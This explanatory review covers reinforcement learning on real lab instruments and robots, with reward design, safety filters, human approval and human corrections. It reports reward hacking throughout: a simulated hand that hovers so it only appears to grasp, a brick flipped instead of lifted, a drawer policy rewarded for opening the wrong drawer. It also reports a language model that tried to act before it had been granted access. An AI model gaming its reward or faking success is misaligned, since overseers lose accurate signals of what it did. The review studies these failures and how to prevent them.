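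The agent had five possible actions. Each raised the tip by 0.1 ångström (a hundred-thousandth of a micrometre), either straight up or with a small sideways shift. The reward was 0.01 for each step, −1 for a broken bond and +1 for success. Because every action raised the tip, the agent could collect more step rewards only by lifting the molecule higher. Without that constraint, a reward for every step can encourage an agent to stall, like the boat that went in circles.

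The small reward mattered because a successful lift takes about 140 steps. With the team's discount factor of 0.97, the final +1 is worth only about 0.015 at the start, while the small rewards along the way are worth about 0.33 in total. Without the small rewards, almost nothing would have led an agent near the surface to prefer a path that got far before failing.

The agent's only input was the position of the tip, because the microscope can't image a molecule while moving it. The team tried adding the electric current through the tip and the change in force as inputs, but these varied too much to help the agent learn quickly. The team could still use them to detect how an attempt ended. A broken bond reduces the current at least tenfold, and if the tip is more than 14 ångströms up with the bond intact, the molecule must be free, since it is only 11.5 ångströms long. The team then confirmed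 each success by putting the molecule down elsewhere and imaging the hole it had left.

### Learning before the tip changes

The atoms at the end of the tip sometimes rearrange, which alters the strength of the bond and can make earlier experience useless. The agent therefore had to learn within a limited number of attempts. In a simulation, the standard algorithm typically needed more than 150 attempts, so Leinen and colleagues made two changes.

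First, they added a learned model of the task. The next position of the tip is easy to calculate, so the model only had to supply the reward. It gave −1 at positions where the bond had already broken and 0.01 everywhere else. The model produced 90% of the training examples, and real attempts produced the rest. It treats every untested position as safe, which would be too risky on an accelerator but suits a task where failures have minor consequences.

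The second change made the agent avoid known failures more strongly. Suppose one action from the next position has a predicted value of 0.2 and another has −0.2. In ordinary training, the position's value depends mostly on the better action, because the agent is expected to choose it. Leinen and colleagues instead gave the worse action about 98% of the weight during training, so the position counted as −0.19. The low values assigned to breaking a bond therefore spread back to earlier positions, and the agent turned away sooner. When it acted, it still chose the better action. Avoiding failures wasn't enough by itself, because a simpler program that only stayed as far as possible from past failures got stuck in dead ends and never freed a molecule.

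With both changes, the agent learned fast enough to use on the microscope, and one image shows 16 holes that it made. Leinen and colleagues measured performance by the number of attempts the agent needed, which depended heavily on the tip. Agents that had already solved the task once needed fewer attempts on average, even with a different tip, because they had learned which direction to peel the molecule.

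The success rates in these experiments depend on which failures count. The team counted a failure against the agent only if the same tip had worked in another experiment. If a tip never succeeded, the team blamed the tip, but acknowledged that the agent might have been at fault. It also excluded the 20% of experiments in which the tip changed. This makes the agents easier to compare, but an unattended system would have to cope with such changes. In *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, Chen, Aapro and colleagues (2022) later used reinforcement learning to move single atoms, where tips can change in the same way. *Concept for the Real-Time Monitoring of Molecular Configurations during Manipulation* addresses the other difficulty by estimating the molecule's shape from force measurements during the lift.

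### Bounds on heat, pressure and mixtures

Software has to enforce the stated limits in a laboratory that uses larger volumes, heat or pressure, because small quantities don't protect it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Self-Optimization of Flow Chemistry*, Yewale, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make an imine, a building block for medicines, in a reactor tube. The agent trained on a model of the reactor fitted to measurements, and the researchers then tested its chosen conditions on the real reactor. The stated maximum temperature was 330 kelvin, but one of the reported solutions was at 330.59, and one training episode included 338. A fraction of a degree hardly matters in this reaction, but the training program apparently didn't enforce the range.

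*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety filter for such limits in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The filter restricts how fast the system can approach a limit. For a heater that directly controls the rate of warming, the rule could be

$$\frac{dT}{dt}\le \gamma\,(T_{\max}-T)$$

Here T is the temperature and γ sets how quickly it may approach the limit. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C the filter allows warming of up to 2 °C a minute, so it would reduce a requested rate of 5 °C a minute to 2 °C a minute. At 78 °C it allows only 0.2 °C a minute. If the reaction gives off heat that the filter's model leaves out, the temperature can pass the limit even though the filter approved every command.

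Incompatible chemicals need a different kind of check. A dangerous mixture has no slightly safer version, so the program has to reject it. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) runs this check in a simulated copy of the laboratory before anything moves, and also checks container volumes and stirring speeds. Such a check can only catch hazards that somebody has entered. If it compares chemicals in pairs, it could also miss a danger that arises only after several additions, which matters for an agent that chooses long sequences.

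Checks on commands also miss accidents that happen while a robot carries them out. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that laboratory robots may not detect a dropped vial, and that their navigation sensors can miss small spills. *Chemist Eye* monitors the room for fires and people without protective equipment.

### Language models that propose experiments

Many of the newest systems use language models instead of trained controllers. AlphaFlow's agent learned from its own experiments, maximised a reward and chose from four liquids. A language model, by contrast, has finished its training before it reaches the laboratory, receives its goal in words and can request anything its tools accept. *AutoLabs* (2025), for example, turns written instructions into steps for a liquid-handling robot. Since there may be no numerical reward to correct, the designer has to rely more on clear instructions and on limits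 built into the tools.

In *PUDA* (2026), a language model can combine commands that people have reviewed but can't rewrite the code that moves the hardware. The laboratory can also require a person's approval before the system heats a reactor, applies a voltage or uses up a sample.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested human approval on a real instrument in Toronto. People prepared 28 small reactions for making a dye, and a language model chose the order in which to analyse them. A researcher first approved the measurement method, the sample volume, the number of injections and the list of reactions. The model made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. In one, the model tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on the model's access. Most of the others were duplicate requests or conflicts over use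 of the instrument.

These checks controlled access to the instrument but did not assess chemical hazards, and the emergency stop remained untested. When the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, the interface did not allow changes to an approved plan, so the change went directly into the campaign record without formal approval.

The same experiment shows how an indirect measure can mislead. Two of the oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made less than a tenth as much dye as the best one. An agent rewarded for consuming the starting material would have ranked them highly. Liu and colleagues measured the dye itself, had three chemists review the model's identification of it, and confirmed its identity with a separately made sample.

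### What the lack of reported failures means

There seems to be no published case of a trained agent exploiting a faulty reward in a chemistry laboratory. AlphaFlow's two rejected rewards come closest, but Volk and colleagues present them as reasons for their design and do not describe training an agent on them.

This lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that the rewards are sound. Few laboratories have trained agents on real reactions, and papers usually describe the reward that worked, not the ones the team abandoned. Indirect measurements can also hide failures. Engineers could see the currents when TCV's agent misused its coils, but a batch of poor particles with an excellent spectrum looks like a success unless someone examines the particles another way.

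A reward can also be misspecified without anyone calling it a failure. Yewale and colleagues wanted to maximise production of the imine but rewarded its concentration. One of their solutions reached 1.80 moles per litre after 2.1 minutes in the reactor, and another reached 1.83 after 3.8 minutes. The second earns a higher reward, although the first would make about 78% more imine per minute.

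## Robots that learn with real hardware

When a robot's reward is wrong, anyone watching the arm can often see the failure, whereas a chemist may need a second instrument to notice a similar failure. This may be why robotics has some of the best-documented reward failures, including two from 2017 that happened in simulation.

### A brick, a grasp and a drawer

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a toy brick and stack it on another. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack made no progress, since random movements almost never stack two bricks. The team therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for lifting it, compared with 1 for stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues explain that an early version of the lifting reward measured the height of the brick's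 underside, so the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues also trained the agent without the intermediate rewards, by starting episodes at random points along successful attempts. The agent was then often close to finishing, so a reward for the finished stack was enough. This removes the faulty reward, but somebody has to supply the successful attempts.

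The intermediate rewards caused another failure, in which the agent held the brick and never stacked it. This happened because the agent had to give up the reward for holding the brick before it could earn the reward for stacking it.

The other 2017 example, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, had no reward formula. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the better one, and the training program fitted a reward to these choices. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. But on a grasping task, the simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was holding the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

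People preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, so training made that behaviour more common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as deceptively shaping what the person sees, though the agent didn't need any notion of deception to learn it.

A similar failure has since reached a physical robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used a reward model called Robometer, a neural network that looks at camera images and an instruction and estimates the chance that the robot has succeeded. In simulation, they trained policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in 120 trials for each row:

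| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, but opened the upper one |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the middle drawer | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. On the usual accuracy test, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that barely moved anything. Training with Robometer also appeared to work when judged by success rate alone.

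Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy. If p₀ is an outcome's share of attempts before training, its share afterwards is

$$p(\text{outcome}) \;\propto\; p_0(\text{outcome})\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{outcome}\right]$$

where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger training. With weak training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if another outcome scores higher. The table applies a simplified version to the simulated results. It gives every attempt the average score for its outcome and uses β = 0.5, chosen to fit:

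| Outcome in simulation | Share before | Average score | Calculated share after | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Upper drawer opened instead | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

A designer can therefore check a reward before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes and comparing their average scores. In nine sets of training runs, this check correctly predicted whether the reward would make wrong-object failures more common. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training.

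They fixed this by putting every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place in the simulator, then having Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer no longer scored as progress. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The fix needs a simulator that can move objects back instantly, so it wouldn't work directly for an arm that learns in the real world.

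### From simulated legs to real ones

Most legged robots learn to walk in simulation. The policy usually chooses a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second, and a controller in the motor's firmware turns that into a torque thousands of times a second:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}}-q)-K_d\,\dot q$$

Here q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed, so the joint behaves like a spring with some friction. In a webinar for the company Humanoid, Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin recommends choosing the stiffness K_p so that the motor reaches its maximum torque only when the target is at the opposite end of the joint's range. For a joint with a range of 2 radians and a maximum torque of 40 newton-metres (N·m), K_p would be 20. If K_p were 200, an error of only 0.2 radians would produce full torque. Most random actions early in training would then push the joint with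 full torque in one direction or the other, and the agent would learn little about the effects of smaller torques.

The simulated motor also has to respond like the real one. For *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) attached a known load to a motor and drove the motor back and forth at different frequencies. They then adjusted five parameters of the simulated motor, including its friction and maximum torque, until it moved the same way. Morgenstein mentions another option, which is to train a neural network on measurements of how the real motor responds to commands.

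Haarnoja and colleagues used domain randomisation for what the motor model left out. Their humanoid robots were 51 cm tall and weighed 3.5 kg. In each episode, the program varied the floor's friction, attached up to 0.5 kg to the robot's body, shifted the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees and delayed the sensor readings by 10 to 50 milliseconds. It also shoved the robot every one to three seconds. Policies trained without any of this fell over every step or two on the real robot. With it, the transfer worked fairly well:

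| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |
| Kicking speed | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Goals in 50 attempts | 35 | 29 |

With 50 attempts each, the difference in goals could easily be due to chance. The motor model assumed that a motor always delivers the requested torque, but a real motor can't do this as its battery runs down, so the robots could play for only five to ten minutes per charge.

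The simulator also did not model gear breakage. On the real robots, hard kicks and lively gaits often broke the gears in the knees. This was a specification failure, because the reward encouraged speed and goals but did not yet account for wear. The team added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 N·m at the knee. The simulated motor could produce only 4.1 N·m, so the penalty must have been aimed mainly at impacts with the ground and the ball, and limiting the motor's torque would not have been enough to protect the gears.

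The agent had also learned to lean forward, which made it faster but often made the real robot fall. A reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright reduced this. With both changes, the policies rarely broke knee gears.

A filter outside the policy smoothed its commands. Each new command was 80% of the previous one plus 20% of the policy's latest output. At 40 commands a second, if the policy's output changed suddenly, the jo
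ints' targets moved about two-thirds of the way to the new value in an eighth of a second. The filter sets a hard limit on sudden changes, whereas a penalty on jerky movement only discourages them.

Penalties for effort and jerkiness also take time to work. Morgenstein gives them much smaller weights than the main task, so the agent learns the task first. The total reward levels off while the movements are still rough. Morgenstein then keeps training for two to five times as long, until the movements become smooth.

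Penalties can also make the total reward negative, so the agent learns to fall over to end the episode, as in the shower example. Morgenstein prevents this with a bonus for every step the robot survives. But a robot can avoid falling by doing very little. When Haarnoja and colleagues penalised their agents for being on the ground, some learned only to get up and stand still, despite extra rewards for walking. Agents rewarded only for scoring goals rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. The team solved both problems by first training separate policies for getting up and for scoring, then using them to guide the final policy.

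Dharna and colleagues describe another team's search for simulated humanoid gaits that used the feet to different degrees. The team removed the usual rule that ends an episode if the humanoid's body drops too low. The agent immediately fell and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The rule mainly saves computing time and makes learning easier, but it had also helped define what counted as walking.

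A target that is too ambitious can leave the agent with no useful signal, as the narrow X-point reward did on TCV. Suppose the reward is e^(−error²), with the error in metres per second. If the target is 5 m/s, going from standing still to 0.5 m/s raises the robot's reward by about two billionths. If the target is 1 m/s, the same change raises the reward from 0.37 to 0.78. Morgenstein describes training Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot by starting with targets of up to 1 m/s and raising them as it improved. The real robot eventually ran at over 5 m/s, compared with 1.25 m/s for its factory controller.

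### Rewards written by language models

Tuning all these terms by hand is slow, so researchers have had language models write them. In a method called Eureka, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The method trains a policy with each one, scores the policies on the task and gives the results back to the language model, which writes improved versions. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for real robots, using GPT-4.

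A simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors, since they never burn out. A reward with a torque penalty may produce a slower robot, so the search will tend to discard that reward. To correct for this, Ma and colleagues first instructed the language model to include terms for stability and smooth movement. They decided against adding fixed safety terms afterwards, because a badly weighted one can make the robot too cautious to do anything.

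The instruction affects only what the language model proposes. The search still selects the candidate with the highest task score in simulation, even if that candidate has the weakest safety terms.

The language model also chose the ranges for domain randomisation. To guide it, the program changed one physical property of the simulation at a time and recorded the values at which an initial policy still worked. The team then tested the policies on a small four-legged robot, with a target speed of 2 m/s:

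| Reward | Randomisation | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 m/s |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0 m/s |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka | Full workable ranges | 1.43 m/s |
| DrEureka | Language model, given workable ranges | 1.66 m/s on average, 1.83 m/s at best |
| DrEureka | Language model, not given them | 0.09 m/s |

The safety instruction seems to have made the biggest difference. When neither policy was trained with randomisation, only the one whose reward included safety terms walked.

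When the language model had to choose the ranges without the workable values, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues could not tell from simulation which of the 16 policies in each group would work, so they tried them all on the robot. That is reasonable for a machine costing less than $10,000, but the best speed is partly a result of choosing the fastest policy after testing.

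Reward models such as Robometer go further and replace the written formula with a neural network that scores the images. This saves even more work, but engineers can no longer read the reward. They can see that a program has no torque term, but they can find the problem with the drawers only by comparing the scores for different kinds of failure.

### How a safety filter works

The safety terms above are all penalties. A safety filter instead checks each action just before the robot carries it out. Take a sliding joint that is approaching a mechanical stop. If d is the remaining distance, the filter limits the speed v to

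$$v \le \alpha\, d$$

With α set to 2 per second, the filter treats a request for 0.5 m/s as follows:

| Distance to the stop | Highest speed allowed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.01 m | 0.02 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The policy has full control until the joint is 0.25 m from the stop. After that, the joint slows down steadily. At the highest speed allowed, a joint 10 cm from the stop would be 1.4 cm away after one second and 0.2 cm away after two, and would never reach it. The heater rule in *Safe-SDL* works the same way, with temperature in place of distance.

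The general version uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter chooses the action u that is closest to the requested one while keeping h from falling too fast:

$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{requested}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u)\ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here x is the machine's state and ḣ is the rate of change of h. The smaller h is, the more slowly it may fall, so a machine that starts safe stays safe. For the joint, h is the distance d and ḣ is −v, which gives the speed limit above.

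The filter chooses the safe action closest to the requested one, so it changes only the unsafe part of the movement. Suppose an arm 0.1 m from a wall is commanded to move towards it at 0.5 m/s and along it at 0.3 m/s. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and keeps the 0.3 m/s along it.

All this depends on the filter's model of the machine. The speed rule assumes that the joint can change speed instantly. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 0.5 m/s takes

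$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{0.5^2}{2\times 1}=0.125\text{ m}$$

A joint that is already moving at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.1 m from the stop will therefore hit it, even though the filter correctly commands 0.2 m/s. If the filter had been on from further away, it would have started braking at 0.25 m, which needs a deceleration of exactly 1 m/s². A better barrier function subtracts the braking distance from the start:

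$$h = d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

This version depends on an accurate value of a. If the arm picks up something heavy and can brake only half as hard, it needs twice the distance to stop.

If the distance reading is 2 cm too high, the filter will still allow 4 cm/s when the joint reaches the stop. Designers can add a margin for sensor errors, but then the robot can't use the last part of its range. Sometimes no available action meets every limit, for example when an arm is moving too fast between two obstacles, so the filter also needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

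A filter also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the policy requests 0.5 m/s and the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. If the training program records the request, every speed above 0.2 m/s appears to have the same result, so the agent doesn't learn to request lower speeds. The policy may come to rely on the filter and hit the stop if someone later loosens the filter. If the program records 0.2 m/s instead, the critic learns the effect of that speed, but this works only for algorithms that can learn from actions the policy didn't choose. Other algorithms have to record the request and treat the filter as part of the machine.

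Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of the change, here 0.3², or 0.09, so that the policy learns to stay within the limits. If the penalty is too large, the robot will avoid the area near the stop even when its task is there. Keeping the filter on during training also helps. The most cautious tearing controller on DIII-D had trained without the minimum beam power that later overrode its commands.

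### Learning with a person's hand on the controls

A person can also override a robot's actions while it learns. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Berkeley, describes a system called HIL-SERL that learns entirely on real arms. (Its lead author is a different Luo from the one behind *CriticHack*.)

For each task, an operator first steers the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples are used to train a classifier that gives a reward when it labels the camera images as a success. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising. Whenever the arm gets stuck or is heading for a situation it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The program adds these corrections to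 both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and each update samples equally from the two sets.

Using a classifier as the reward can be risky. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can learn to reach states that are unlike the training examples and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. It addresses this by having a person label some of the states the robot reaches. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples when their classifier made mistakes, and report that it was generally more than 95% accurate. Even a small error rate matters because the classifier evaluates so many images in each episode.

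A robot that takes random actions near delicate parts also needs a limit on its force. A controller beneath the policy makes the arm move as if a spring were pulling it towards a target position, and limits how far the target can be from the arm. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a maximum distance of 1 cm, for example, the spring pulls with at most 10 newtons. This limit doesn't require a model of what the arm is touching.

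The table compares HIL-SERL with policies that only imitated people, for five of the tasks:

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |

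Each figure comes from 100 trials, so even a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would matter on a production line. The comparison is fair for most tasks, because the imitation policies had as many practice episodes as HIL-SERL and roughly as many corrections. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so the agent was rewarded for finishing faster than its human teachers.

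The share of time under human control fell to zero as the policies improved. To test how much the corrections mattered, the team trained other policies with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. These policies succeeded in all trials of flipping an object in a pan, 48% of trials with the memory card, and none with the dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks.

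Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task themselves. The critic then overestimates how good the situations before the takeover were, because the policy can't yet do what the operator did.

An operator's corrections also protect the equipment, though mostly against slow mistakes. The robots trained on real computer parts, which survived, since the finished computer started up. An operator couldn't usefully correct a whip in mid-swing, so the team used only demonstrations for the Jenga task. Corrections also require an operator to watch the robot throughout the hours of training, or at least until it rarely needs help.

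Newer systems try to learn more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts with 20 demonstrations and uses people's actions to shape the critic's predictions for similar actions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several others. RaC learns from corrections how to recover from mistakes in long tasks. ConRFT and HAPO fine-tune large models that turn images and instructions into movements, and HAPO uses corrections to steer its model away from bad movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* criticises this line of work for making reinforcement learning handle the whole task instead of separating its stages, and for not explicitly preparing the robot for changes in what its cameras see.
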